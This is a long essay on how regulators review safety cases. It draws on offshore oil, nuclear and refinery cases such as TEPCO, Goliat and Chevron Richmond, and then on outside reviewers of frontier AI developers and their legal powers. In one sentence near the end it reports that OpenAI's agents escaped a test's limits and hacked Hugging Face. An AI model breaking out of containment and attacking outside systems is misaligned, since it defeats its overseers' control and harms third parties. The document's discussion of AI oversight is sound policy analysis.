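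In 2000 the Public Accounts Committee found the ministry's assurances about the software unconvincing. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*, the committee was surprised that the ministry had paid for independent expert advice and then gone to full release without following it. The ministry did not accept that the process had been flawed, and said the helicopter had arrived on time and under budget.

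## What does the reviewer take on trust, and what happens when the trust is misplaced?

A reviewer can read the right page of a safety case and still be misled if the facts on it are false. In its policy, NOPSEMA tells assessors to make the "fundamental assumption" that the operator's information is correct, wording it also used in an earlier version (NOPSEMA, 2021). Assessors judge a case on the operator's submission and written answers to their questions, but they may also consider other relevant information if it is current and correct.

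A small team could hardly check every fact in a safety case. Suppose a 600-page case contains 1,000 checkable facts, and each takes half an hour to check. That would take 500 hours, whereas the fees for moving a North Sea platform to the 2015 rules paid for about 32 hours. Most of the facts would probably be true, and the regulator would have spent its time confirming them instead of asking whether the fire wall would hold for long enough. The rule of taking facts on trust also makes it clear that the operator is responsible for them. If assessors vouched for the facts, an operator could blame the regulator when one was wrong.

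Assessors who follow the rule can still notice contradictions or bad reasoning in a case. But on the hypothetical platform, they could easily miss a problem with the pipeline valve. The operator might have invented the valve's test results. It might have left out a hazard, such as an anchor that could break the pipe between the valve and the platform. Or the valve, which closed in one minute when it was new, might now take five. Regulators have encountered real cases of all three problems.

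### False records at TEPCO

In August 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) gave the Japanese government a list of 29 suspect inspection records from 13 nuclear reactors, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). A subsidiary of General Electric had carried out the inspections. Many of the records concerned cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor's fuel.

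TEPCO later admitted acting inappropriately in 16 of the 29 cases. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* shows that in at least six of them, the English version of the inspection report mentioned cracks that the Japanese version left out. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO fixed clamps to a cracked part of the core spray system and painted them black to hide them.

Visiting the plant did not necessarily help. In 1998, after an anonymous tip about cracks, officials from the trade ministry, which then regulated nuclear power, went to Fukushima Daiichi to look at a core shroud from Unit 2. TEPCO used a metal plate to hide cracks from them. It also asked for the cracks to be deleted from the English report, so that the two versions would match if the ministry compared them.

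Some of the 29 records were less serious. According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), the nuclear safety agency's preliminary view was that six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements and that 14 involved no problem, only differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE. But the agency could reach that view only once it had the records, and until then TEPCO had been deciding which cracks to tell it about.

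The truth came out because someone who had inspected the reactors told the ministry in 2000. According to Modern Power Systems, the ministry then spent two years working with TEPCO to resolve the discrepancies, without formally ordering new inspections. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* recounts a report in the Yomiuri newspaper that the ministry had conspired with TEPCO to suppress the information. The agency also named the informant, which must have discouraged others from coming forward.

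The ministry might have discovered much of this earlier if it had routinely obtained inspection reports directly from GE. An official with a dictionary could have compared the English and Japanese versions and found cracks that appeared in only one. This would not have worked where TEPCO had the English version changed too, but TEPCO would have had to persuade GE's staff to help hide the cracks every time.

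TEPCO later also admitted faking a test at another plant in 1992, when an emergency cooling pump failed during a government inspection. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that TEPCO would probably escape punishment because the three-year time limit had passed. Such a short limit weakens the deterrent, because a company can avoid the penalty by hiding the falsification for three years.

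### Tsunami risk at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami over the sea defences at Fukushima Daiichi. The flood knocked out the power the plant needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake researchers said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast, including the stretch near Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assessment to calculate a possible tsunami height of 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for further study instead of building new defences. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

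A reviewer reading TEPCO's tsunami assessment before then would have found a much lower wave and protective measures designed for it. The arithmetic could have been entirely correct, so to object, the reviewer needed to know that TEPCO had left out a plausible earthquake.

However, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported in 2012 that both the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulators knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. TEPCO's silence about the 2008 calculation therefore explains only part of the failure.

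The commission called the relationship "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It found that Japan's regulators knew less than the companies and had come to depend on their expertise. For example, the regulators told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked the operators to write the justification.

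An inexperienced reviewer can easily fall into this habit without being dishonest. If the only people who understand a hazard work for the operator, the reviewer will ask them whether it matters, and may then repeat their answer as the regulator's own judgement. In this case, though, the regulators could have turned to the government's earthquake researchers, who did not work for TEPCO and had published their warning nine years before the disaster.

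Hiring from industry can make a regulator less dependent on operators for technical advice, but the new staff may feel loyal to their old colleagues. Norway's offshore regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), makes recruits wait two years before they supervise a former employer. *Evaluering av Petroleumstilsynet* (Haugen, Bye and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation for the Norwegian government, found that people in the industry mostly regarded the PSA as independent, but some doubted that two years was long enough.

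### When the platform no longer matches the paper

An operator can describe its platform honestly and then let the equipment decay. British inspectors looked for such decay between 2004 and 2007 in a campaign called Key Programme 3. They visited nearly 100 offshore installations run by 33 companies, concentrating on the equipment that prevents or limits a major accident.

HSE sent teams of three, usually two specialists from different disciplines and a general inspector. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, the teams rated each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green if it complied. Offshore Technology reported that 58% of the installations were red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It also reported that 16% were red, which would be about 16 installations if that is a percentage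 of all installations, or nine if it is a percentage of only the red and amber ones.

Each of these installations needed an accepted safety case to operate. Powell (2008), then head of HSE's offshore division, wrote in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that many companies claimed in their safety cases to manage safety better than average through continuous improvement, but few had the formal management structures to achieve it.

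Inspectors also found that companies often had no measurable standard for their safety equipment, or used the same standard on platforms with different systems. Powell's examples of such standards include the maximum time a valve may take to close. Without one, a crew could test the hypothetical pipeline valve every month, record that it had closed, and never find out that it took five minutes. Powell also reported that complete safety systems were tested too little and that the condition of valves and other secondary equipment was still declining.

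On the ten mobile drilling rigs in the programme, inspectors were worried about the water sprays and about the doors and ventilation of the refuges where crews would shelter from a fire. HSE had known since Piper Alpha that these mattered. The rigs were still in better condition overall than the other installations, perhaps partly because customers audit a rig before hiring it.

The companies had cut back on maintenance in the 1990s, when oil was cheap and they expected the North Sea to run out sooner than it did. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, which would take one person working 1,600 hours a year more than 16 years to clear. A reviewer who accepts a safety case is therefore also trusting the operator to keep paying for maintenance if the oil price falls.

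The industry's trade body rejected the suggestion that the installations were unsafe, saying that HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they were. This is a reasonable objection to treating every amber rating as a sign of impending disaster, though HSE did serve 18 notices during the programme that ordered improvements or prohibited an activity. The ratings measure the condition of the equipment, not the number of false statements in safety cases, and they relied partly on companies' answers to inspectors' questions. But they are good evidence that an accepted safety case was a poor guide to the platform's condition several years later.

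The campaign also seems to have worked. SHP reported that by 2009 the industry had made good progress on the condition of its plant but still had work to do to maintain it.

### Goliat and the Norwegian model

Norway's offshore regulator, the PSA (now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), relies on trust more openly than NOPSEMA or HSE. Until 1985 Norway had detailed rules and a regulator that concentrated on inspection. Companies did no more than satisfy the inspectors, according to the authority's *Report from the Auditor General* (2019). Norway then gave companies more responsibility for finding and correcting their own failings, while the PSA mainly checked that they had systems for doing so.

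The Goliat oil platform in the Barents Sea tested this approach. The Italian company Eni operated it, and the Norwegian company Equinor, then called Statoil, was its partner. By 2016 the project had cost more than 50 billion kroner, about 18 billion over plan, and the price of oil had nearly halved in autumn 2014, so both companies had good reason to want production to start.

The Office of the Auditor General (2019), which examines the work of Norwegian government bodies for parliament, found that the PSA trusted Eni less than it would normally trust an operator. The PSA therefore asked Equinor to review whether the Goliat platform was ready. On 19 January 2016, before Equinor had finished, the PSA consented to the platform's use on condition that Eni completed the outstanding work.

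Equinor reported on 12 February that a lot of work remained and that Eni did not have a full overview of it. Eni's staff disagreed about how much progress they had made in controlling ignition sources (equipment that could ignite leaking gas). The PSA never asked for the report, because it assumed the two companies would deal with the findings. On 11 March both companies wrote to say Goliat was ready, and production began the next day. A gas leak stopped production five weeks later, the day before the official opening.

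The PSA had found problems with ignition sources every year from 2012 to 2015. Eni claimed to have corrected serious breaches when it had not. In September 2017, while production was stopped for maintenance, the PSA found more problems and ordered Eni not to restart until it had dealt with them. This time inspectors went aboard to check before the PSA let production resume in December.

Workers and others sent the PSA eight reports of concern about Goliat's electrical system between October 2015 and August 2017, five of them before it gave consent. The PSA followed up by writing to the people who had sent the reports and asking Eni for documents. Asking an operator for documents is a poor way to check a warning that the operator's own account is wrong.

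The investigators also found that the PSA identified an average of three breaches per supervisory activity when it physically checked conditions on the platform or in the shipyard, compared with 0.5 when it relied on documents and interviews. The PSA may have chosen to inspect where it already expected trouble, which would exaggerate the difference, but that probably doesn't explain all of a sixfold gap.

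Eni, Equinor and the platform's safety representatives all told the investigators that consent had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. That is a fair defence of the officials who gave consent in January, but a weaker one of what happened in March, because by then the PSA could have learned much more just by asking for Equinor's report.

The Auditor General found similar problems at Mongstad, an onshore plant run by Equinor. The PSA knew about repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog there, but in 2016 it audited the maintenance system without checking the plant itself. The plant had a serious gas leak later that year. Equinor's own investigation showed that the company had known more about the problems than it told the PSA.

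The responsible minister objected that Goliat and the other cases were unusually demanding and did not represent Norwegian supervision as a whole. The Auditor General agreed that they had needed special attention, but pointed out that the PSA had followed them more closely than usual. The cases show that even a company the PSA distrusted and watched closely could mislead it, but they are too unusual to show how often companies do.

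### The regulator's reply

The PSA's director, Anne Myhrvold, said Eni had given the authority incorrect information and called this "completely unacceptable", according to NewsinEnglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019). But she defended relying on companies, arguing in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Honestly speaking* that they own the risk and manage it every day, so supervision can only supplement their own checks. She said "the model will collapse" if the regulator cannot rely on them.

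No regulator can inspect everything, but that doesn't settle how much a regulator should check. The PSA could have read Equinor's report without giving up its trust-based model.

Myhrvold promised to demand better evidence that companies had corrected breaches, check more often, and issue formal orders more readily. At a parliamentary hearing, an Equinor executive admitted that the company had not followed up every breach well enough. The head of Vår Energi, Eni's successor at Goliat, said that much work remained but that none of it endangered the people on board, according to Petro.no's *Vi har hatt for stor tillit til oljeselskapene* ("We have trusted the oil companies too much").

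Haugen and colleagues, who interviewed more than 50 people from the industry, found that the PSA now regularly checked whether companies had corrected earlier breaches. All the operators and rig companies they interviewed had noticed the change. Some breaches had not been corrected, so the PSA issued a relatively large number of orders. It did not significantly increase the number of audits, but companies thought each audit had become more demanding.

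Haugen and colleagues could not tell whether Norwegian platforms had become safer. Safety indicators had been stable or slightly worse in recent years, but they might have been worse still without the changes. An audit in late 2021 still found failings at Goliat in the reporting and investigation of incidents, the condition of flexible pipes and the management of safety barriers, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Vår Energi AS Goliat barriers for structures, maritime systems, risers and subsea*.

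### What is candour worth?

A regulator can demand a document it suspects exists, but it can't order an engineer to mention a vague worry about a valve. People volunteer such worries when they expect a sensible conversation to follow, and this is the best argument for a trusting regulator.

Some of the operators' staff whom Haugen and colleagues interviewed thought Norway was losing this advantage. They said a "fear of answering wrongly" made companies less open and honest with the PSA. In one example, an employee could not answer a specific question, and the PSA treated this as a failing in how the company managed competence. A company that has been through this will probably coach its staff before the next visit, or keep the less articulate ones away. Companies also complained that the PSA had become less willing to discuss its findings after an audit.

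They have an obvious interest in gentler supervision, and most union and safety representatives had noticed little change. Many companies also welcomed the closer checks on old breaches, because more breaches were now being fixed. The fear may be real, but no one has measured how much information the PSA has lost because of it.

The earlier, friendlier approach had not made Eni candid either. On Goliat, some of the most useful information came from workers who contacted the PSA themselves, and in Japan it came from a contractor's employee. Regulators can encourage such people to come forward, starting by protecting their names, without being lenient towards the company.

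### Goodwill, legal duty and checked trust

An operator that shares information out of goodwill can stop whenever sharing becomes awkward. Outside evaluators of AI models often depend on the developer's goodwill in the same way, because they see only what the developer agrees to show them. Operators and developers may volunteer more than any law would require, but their goodwill is least reliable when the news is bad.

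A legal duty to tell the truth makes lying riskier if someone can discover the lie in time and the penalty is large enough to matter. TEPCO's lies were not discovered within the three-year time limit. Norway's fines for breaking the rules were too small to matter. Haugen and colleagues put the maximum at just under 1.7 million kroner, or about 0.003% of what Goliat cost, and the PSA could not impose fines for breaches of major accident rules. An order to stop production costs a company far more, but the PSA issued only one from 2013 to 2017, the years that the Auditor General examined.

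Legal duties of candour also do nothing about honest mistakes. BAE's misleading handover of the Nimrod safety case was a failure of honesty, but a manager who wrongly believes that a valve is in good condition does not breach the duty by saying so.

With checked trust, the reviewer believes the operator by default and tests a few statements without saying in advance which ones. Suppose an operator reports that it has corrected 40 breaches, and four of those reports are false. An inspector who checks ten at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one:

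1 − C(36, 10) / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.70

One false report gives the inspector good reason to check the other 30. The method works only if the inspector looks at the equipment or gets the records from someone other than the operator. If Eni had confirmed in writing that it had fixed Goliat's ignition sources, the inspector would still have had to take Eni's word for it.

Checking operators' reports need not make them less candid if the regulator treats an admission differently from a false report. An operator that says its valve has become slow could get time to repair it, with production limited until then. One that reports a repair it never made could lose permission to operate until inspectors have checked its other repairs. Cases where the operator believed its own false report are harder, and the inspector has to find out why nobody on the platform tested the valve.

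## Does an expertise gap argue for safety cases or against them?

Even a reviewer who spot-checks an operator's statements has to rely on the operator for most of the facts in a safety case. Some people conclude from this that the operator should make the argument, because it knows the most. Others conclude that a regulator who knows much less can't tell whether the argument is sound, and would do better to enforce fixed rules.

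### Why the developer should do the work

Buhl and colleagues argue for safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. They employ most of the experts and learn about new systems first, and some of their knowledge is hard to pass on even if the law makes them share information.
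2. Someone has to work out which safety practices are good enough. If the regulator writes specific rules, such as a list of compulsory tests, it has to do this work itself. With safety cases, the developer does it.
3. It is more efficient to give the work to whoever has the knowledge and the staff.
4. The developer must then convince a reviewer, because a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

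They name six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules:

- Experts have little confidence about which precise actions would reduce the risk enough.
- Rules are slow and difficult to change once they exist.
- Developers have much better information and expertise than regulators.
- The activity is high-risk.
- The requirement would apply to only a few developers and systems.
- Those developers can afford the cost and the legal uncertainty.

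Buhl and colleagues conclude that conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases. They are least sure that the risk is high, which they call only "possible" because experts disagree. But they think it is hard to rule out that future systems will be very dangerous, and greater danger makes the cost of a safety case easier to justify.

Disagreement among experts also makes a safety case harder to review. Buhl and colleagues expect people to disagree about what makes an AI safety case adequate, which would leave a regulator without an agreed standard for rejecting a case.

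The fourth step assumes that a bad argument won't convince the reviewer. That holds for a reviewer who knows less than the developer only if judging an argument takes less expertise than making one. Sometimes it does. The Nimrod's reviewers didn't need to understand hot-air ducts to see that BAE had left 40% of the hazards open. But a reviewer could find the flaw in TEPCO's tsunami assessment only by knowing about an earthquake that TEPCO had left out.

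Buhl and colleagues call a capable review body essential and warn against relying too much on safety cases before one exists. They also point out that a regulator may develop less expertise if it never has to specify good practice. Safety cases could therefore widen the expertise gap over time.

### Leveson and confirmation bias

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. One of her main objections is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what you already believe and overlook evidence against it. An engineer whose job is to show that a platform is safe will mostly look for signs that it is.

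The bias can spread to the reviewer. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as having suggested that regulators end up thinking like the people presenting the evidence when they should be opposing them. An expertise gap probably makes this worse. A reviewer who has seen pipeline valves stick can start from that experience, but one who hasn't will picture the fire only as the safety case describes it, with the valve shutting within a minute.

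Peter Ladkin, another participant, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the American aviation regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturers, don't suffer badly from the same bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), from the same mailing list, a contributor reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case regulators. The contributor had seen no systematic bias in how assessors handled either, though this is only one person's impression. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection.

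In a 2014 post to the list, Leveson complained that nobody had collected scientific evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives. She added that the industries with the best accident records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive rules. But airlines fly many aircraft of the same design, so a rule based on one crash can protect all the others, while most offshore platforms are one-offs.

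In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a reply to Leveson's paper, Peter Wilkinson makes a similar point about another of her comparisons, the American nuclear submarine fleet. Wilkinson had regulated North Sea platforms for HSE and was the main architect of Australia's first national offshore safety regulator. He accepts that confirmation bias is an important problem and says it is why both countries put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, a subject he thinks Leveson neglects. This is a good answer where the regulator is strong, but a regulator with much less expertise than the operator lacks the knowledge to challenge it rigorously.

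### Steinzor and the Gulf of Mexico

After the Macondo blowout, a presidential commission recommended that the United States develop something similar to the North Sea safety case, as Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"*. Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed the idea in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), pointing out that the government had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 offshore facilities in the Gulf.

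Britain had about one inspector for every three installations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010). To match that ratio, the United States would have needed nearly 1,200 inspectors, about 21 times as many as it had. Steinzor thought Congress was unlikely to pay for a significant expansion. Many Gulf inspectors also started with little or no experience of deep-water drilling, so new recruits would have needed years of training.

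She also objected that British safety cases are confidential. If a regulator lacks expertise, an insurer or an independent engineer might spot a flaw the regulator missed, but only if they can read the safety case. American pollution permits, which she considered the closest equivalent, are public.

Her criticism of the British risk limits is less convincing. She treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death for a worker as the standard that operators have to meet, and £1 million per life saved as the most they have to spend. But 1 in 1,000 is the highest risk that HSE will tolerate. Operators below that limit must still meet the ALARP test, which can require them to spend more than £1 million per life saved.

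The accident figures don't settle much either. Steinzor reproduces voluntary reports from drilling contractors for 2007 to 2009, which recorded 171 injuries or illnesses causing lost work time in European waters and 108 in American waters, over similar numbers of hours. But they recorded one death in Europe and five in the United States. The numbers are small, and Steinzor warns that slips and falls are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout.

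She wanted compulsory fail-safe equipment, public compliance documents, and strong civil and criminal liability instead of safety cases. Liability doesn't require the regulator to foresee the accident, because investigators can work out afterwards what the company did wrong. But someone with expertise still has to choose the fail-safe equipment.

Some of her evidence also counts against fixed rules. The Gulf inspectors worked with "checklists and pencils" and mostly checked hardware, and they didn't prevent Macondo. She also quotes Lord Cullen, who said the inspections of Piper Alpha missed "clear cut and readily ascertainable deficiencies". The last inspection was only weeks before the fire, and Britain didn't yet have offshore safety cases.

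### What California's regulator lacked

On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire, but they all escaped. About 15,000 local people sought medical treatment.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, responded with a draft report urging California to adopt safety cases for refineries, which it announced in *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* (2013). In a later version, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), the board warned that a safety case becomes "a meaningless document" without independent and competent examination. It said that the regulator needs at least as much knowledge and expertise as the industry, and that assessing a typical new offshore case takes 100 to 300 hours.

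California fell far short of this. It had seven inspectors and a manager for nearly 1,700 hazardous sites, including 14 refineries, and only one of these eight people had a technical background. The inspectors earned about $101,000 a year on average, while the refinery staff they dealt with earned about $188,000.

Suppose each refinery had needed 1,000 hours of review every five years. The reviews would have taken 2,800 hours a year, which is less than two full-time inspectors' work. California could therefore have found the time to read the refineries' cases, though its inspectors might not have understood them. Reviewing all 1,700 sites every five years would have taken more than 40 inspectors, even at 200 hours per site.

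If a regulator must know as much as the industry, Buhl and colleagues' argument is much weaker, because such a regulator could write good rules itself. But the Board's standard seems too strict. A reviewer needs to know how refineries fail, which takes less knowledge than running one. Chevron's 2009 hazard analysis did not mention corrosion as a possible cause of a leak from the pipe that later burst. A reasonably trained reviewer could have checked the analysis against an industry guide that already described the common ways refinery equipment deteriorates.

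The Board postponed a vote on the draft in January 2014, and the version it approved that November called for stronger process safety regulations rather than recommending safety cases by name, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). The Board still wanted technically competent officials to review each refinery's hazard analysis thoroughly.

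Since October 2017, new rules in California have required refineries to review how their equipment could deteriorate and analyse whether their safeguards are effective. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* notes that the regulator can ask for these analyses but doesn't have to review them. The Board accepted this as an adequate alternative in 2021. A refinery may therefore write a much better analysis than before without anyone at the regulator reading it.

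### Do fixed rules need less expertise?

Before the fire, California required refineries to carry out a hazard analysis "appropriate to the complexity of the process". A weak regulator can't really enforce this rule. Its inspectors can confirm that the analysis exists, but they can't judge whether it is appropriate without understanding the process. Chevron's analysis listed safeguards such as effective maintenance and inspection programmes without examining whether they worked.

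State inspectors made three planned inspections of the refinery between 2006 and the fire, spending 150 hours in all, and issued no citations. Federal inspectors enforcing nearly identical rules at refineries elsewhere spent about 1,000 hours on each inspection and found an average of 11 violations. The refineries may have differed, but the contrast suggests that rules of this kind need skilled inspectors with plenty of time.

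A rule could require refineries to measure the wall thickness of every component in hot carbon-steel piping exposed to sulphur. A weak regulator could enforce it by comparing the list of components with the list of measurements and hiring someone to check a few of the measurements with a gauge. The rule might well have prevented the fire. The section that burst corroded faster because it was low in silicon, so measurements elsewhere on the line could have missed the problem.

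There was no such rule. An industry standard, which Chevron had played a major part in developing, recommended but did not require that companies inspect every component. Chevron's own specialists had recommended the same in 2009, but managers at Richmond did not act on the advice. The regulator would have had to know why silicon mattered to write the rule, and many of the people who knew worked for Chevron.

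So fixed rules can reduce the expertise that inspectors need, but the people who write the rules must still have it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Even the American nuclear regulator, which relies more on prescription than ONR, does its own safety calculations.

It can still be cheaper to use the expertise early, because a regulator can borrow experts to write a rule once and then apply it many times. Suppose it takes 10,000 hours to write a good set of rules and 10 hours to check each site against them, while reviewing a safety case takes 200 hours. The two approaches take the same time for N sites when:

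10,000 + 10N = 200N

Rules and safety cases would take the regulator equal time at about 53 sites. For California's 1,700 sites, rules would take 27,000 hours and safety cases 340,000. For ten AI systems, rules would take 10,100 hours and safety cases 2,000, and the gap would grow if the regulator had to keep rewriting the rules as the technology changed. This supports Buhl and colleagues' condition about having few developers, but only if the reviewers can recognise a bad argument.

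Rules also work less well when sites differ. A single closing time for all pipeline valves might be too slow for the hypothetical platform and needlessly fast for one with less gas. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining rules with safety cases. Regulators could use safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, learn from them which practices work, and turn those practices into rules for later systems with similar capabilities.

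### The least a regulator needs

Supporters and opponents of safety cases agree that the regulator must be competent and properly funded. In *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation*, the Center for Progressive Reform, whose president was Steinzor, attacks the British model but also asks Congress to fund regulators adequately. Wilkinson and the Board's staff, who favoured safety cases, wanted the same kind of regulator.

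None of them gives a minimum number of staff, but a regulator would need at least the following:

- People who know how such systems fail and can disagree with the operator without first asking it for the answer.
- Enough time to follow the main arguments and question them. The Board's 100 to 300 hours is a reasonable starting point for a new offshore platform, though not necessarily for an AI system.
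- Power to demand evidence and refuse a case. For AI, Buhl and colleagues add access to the model itself.
- Steady funding and pay that can attract specialists. In 2011 and 2012 HSE paid its two highest grades of offshore inspector the equivalent of $116,000 to $148,000.

A regulator without these can still collect safety cases, and operators will still put a lot of work into them. The likely result is what the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

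Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new review body could start by advising on safety cases and gain the power to decide on them later. Its staff would get practice before anyone depended on their judgement. Until then, the developer would still decide for itself whether its system was safe enough, and it shouldn't be able to present the body's comments as approval.

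## Who reviews AI developers' cases, and with what staff, access and power?

The most prominent outside reviewers of frontier AI are Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the European Union's AI Office, and METR, an American nonprofit. Only the AI Office has legal power over developers. The other three depend on what developers agree to show them and cannot refuse a safety case as HSE or NOPSEMA can.

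### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models before their release. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. But developers submit their models voluntarily. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to submit its latest one in September 2026. This raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

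The Foreign Office maintained in a written parliamentary exchange in December that the institute was still testing the world's most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore 2026, *USA*). Both accounts can be true, because an institute can test most leading models and miss one. An offshore operator cannot choose to skip review.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also works through voluntary agreements. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, perhaps an eighth of the British institute's later budget.

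The AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also has duties unrelated to frontier models.

METR names 27 technical staff on its website, besides its leadership. Donations fund METR, and its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million raised in six months of 2026. It also lists eight reviews, model evaluations and tests of developers' monitoring systems between March and November, which is a lot for a team that also does its own research.

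These reviewers are less independent of each other than they appear. The British institute helps fund METR, and the AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. If METR's methods miss a risk, the AI Office could easily miss it too, just as two reactor control systems can share a bug.

SE Gyges's critique of METR, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), points out that Anthropic employs thousands of people. If it employs 3,000, at $500,000 each a year, it would have about 110 employees for every member of METR's technical staff. It would spend $1.5 billion a year on them, 21 times what METR raised in those six months, before paying for any computing. Most of those employees don't work on risk reports, so the ratio of a report's writers to its reviewers is much smaller than 110 to 1.

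Developers can also outbid reviewers for talent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, about 70 times what METR raised in its fundraising round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, repeats that report and adds that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

| Reviewer | What it may demand by law | Can it stop a release? |
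|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | No |
| US CAISI | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to models | It doesn't approve models in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw them |
| METR | Nothing | No |

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public, if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

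Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office their general safety framework and a report on each new model. In the report, they describe the model's risks and justify their decision to release it. This is probably the closest thing in AI regulation to an offshore safety case, but developers don't have to wait for anyone to accept it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Norway's offshore regulator could fine a company only a tiny fraction of that.

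The law is weaker on what happens inside a company before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission may soon learn whether they are right, because it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

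### What the American bills would add

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the offshore system because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could block a model but would have no agreed test for deciding when to do so.

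British MPs are asking whether the UK needs similar laws. Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) raised the possibility of compulsory safety tests before release.

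### Access by agreement

Without a law, a reviewer has to negotiate with the developer. The developer decides whether to give the reviewer access, what to show and for how long, and the two sides agree on what the reviewer may publish.

METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of "informal pilots", not audits, and it did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. By October 2025, according to METR, it was reviewing an Anthropic risk report using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

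In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. These four stayed to the end, but readers cannot know whether a fifth left because it disliked what METR was finding.

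METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that these terms affected what it published. It needs good working relationships with companies, and this influenced which redactions it resisted. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful regulator might also leave out such a claim, but it wouldn't need the company's invitation to conduct another review.

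On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders who could see the information would instead publish their evidence and reasoning.

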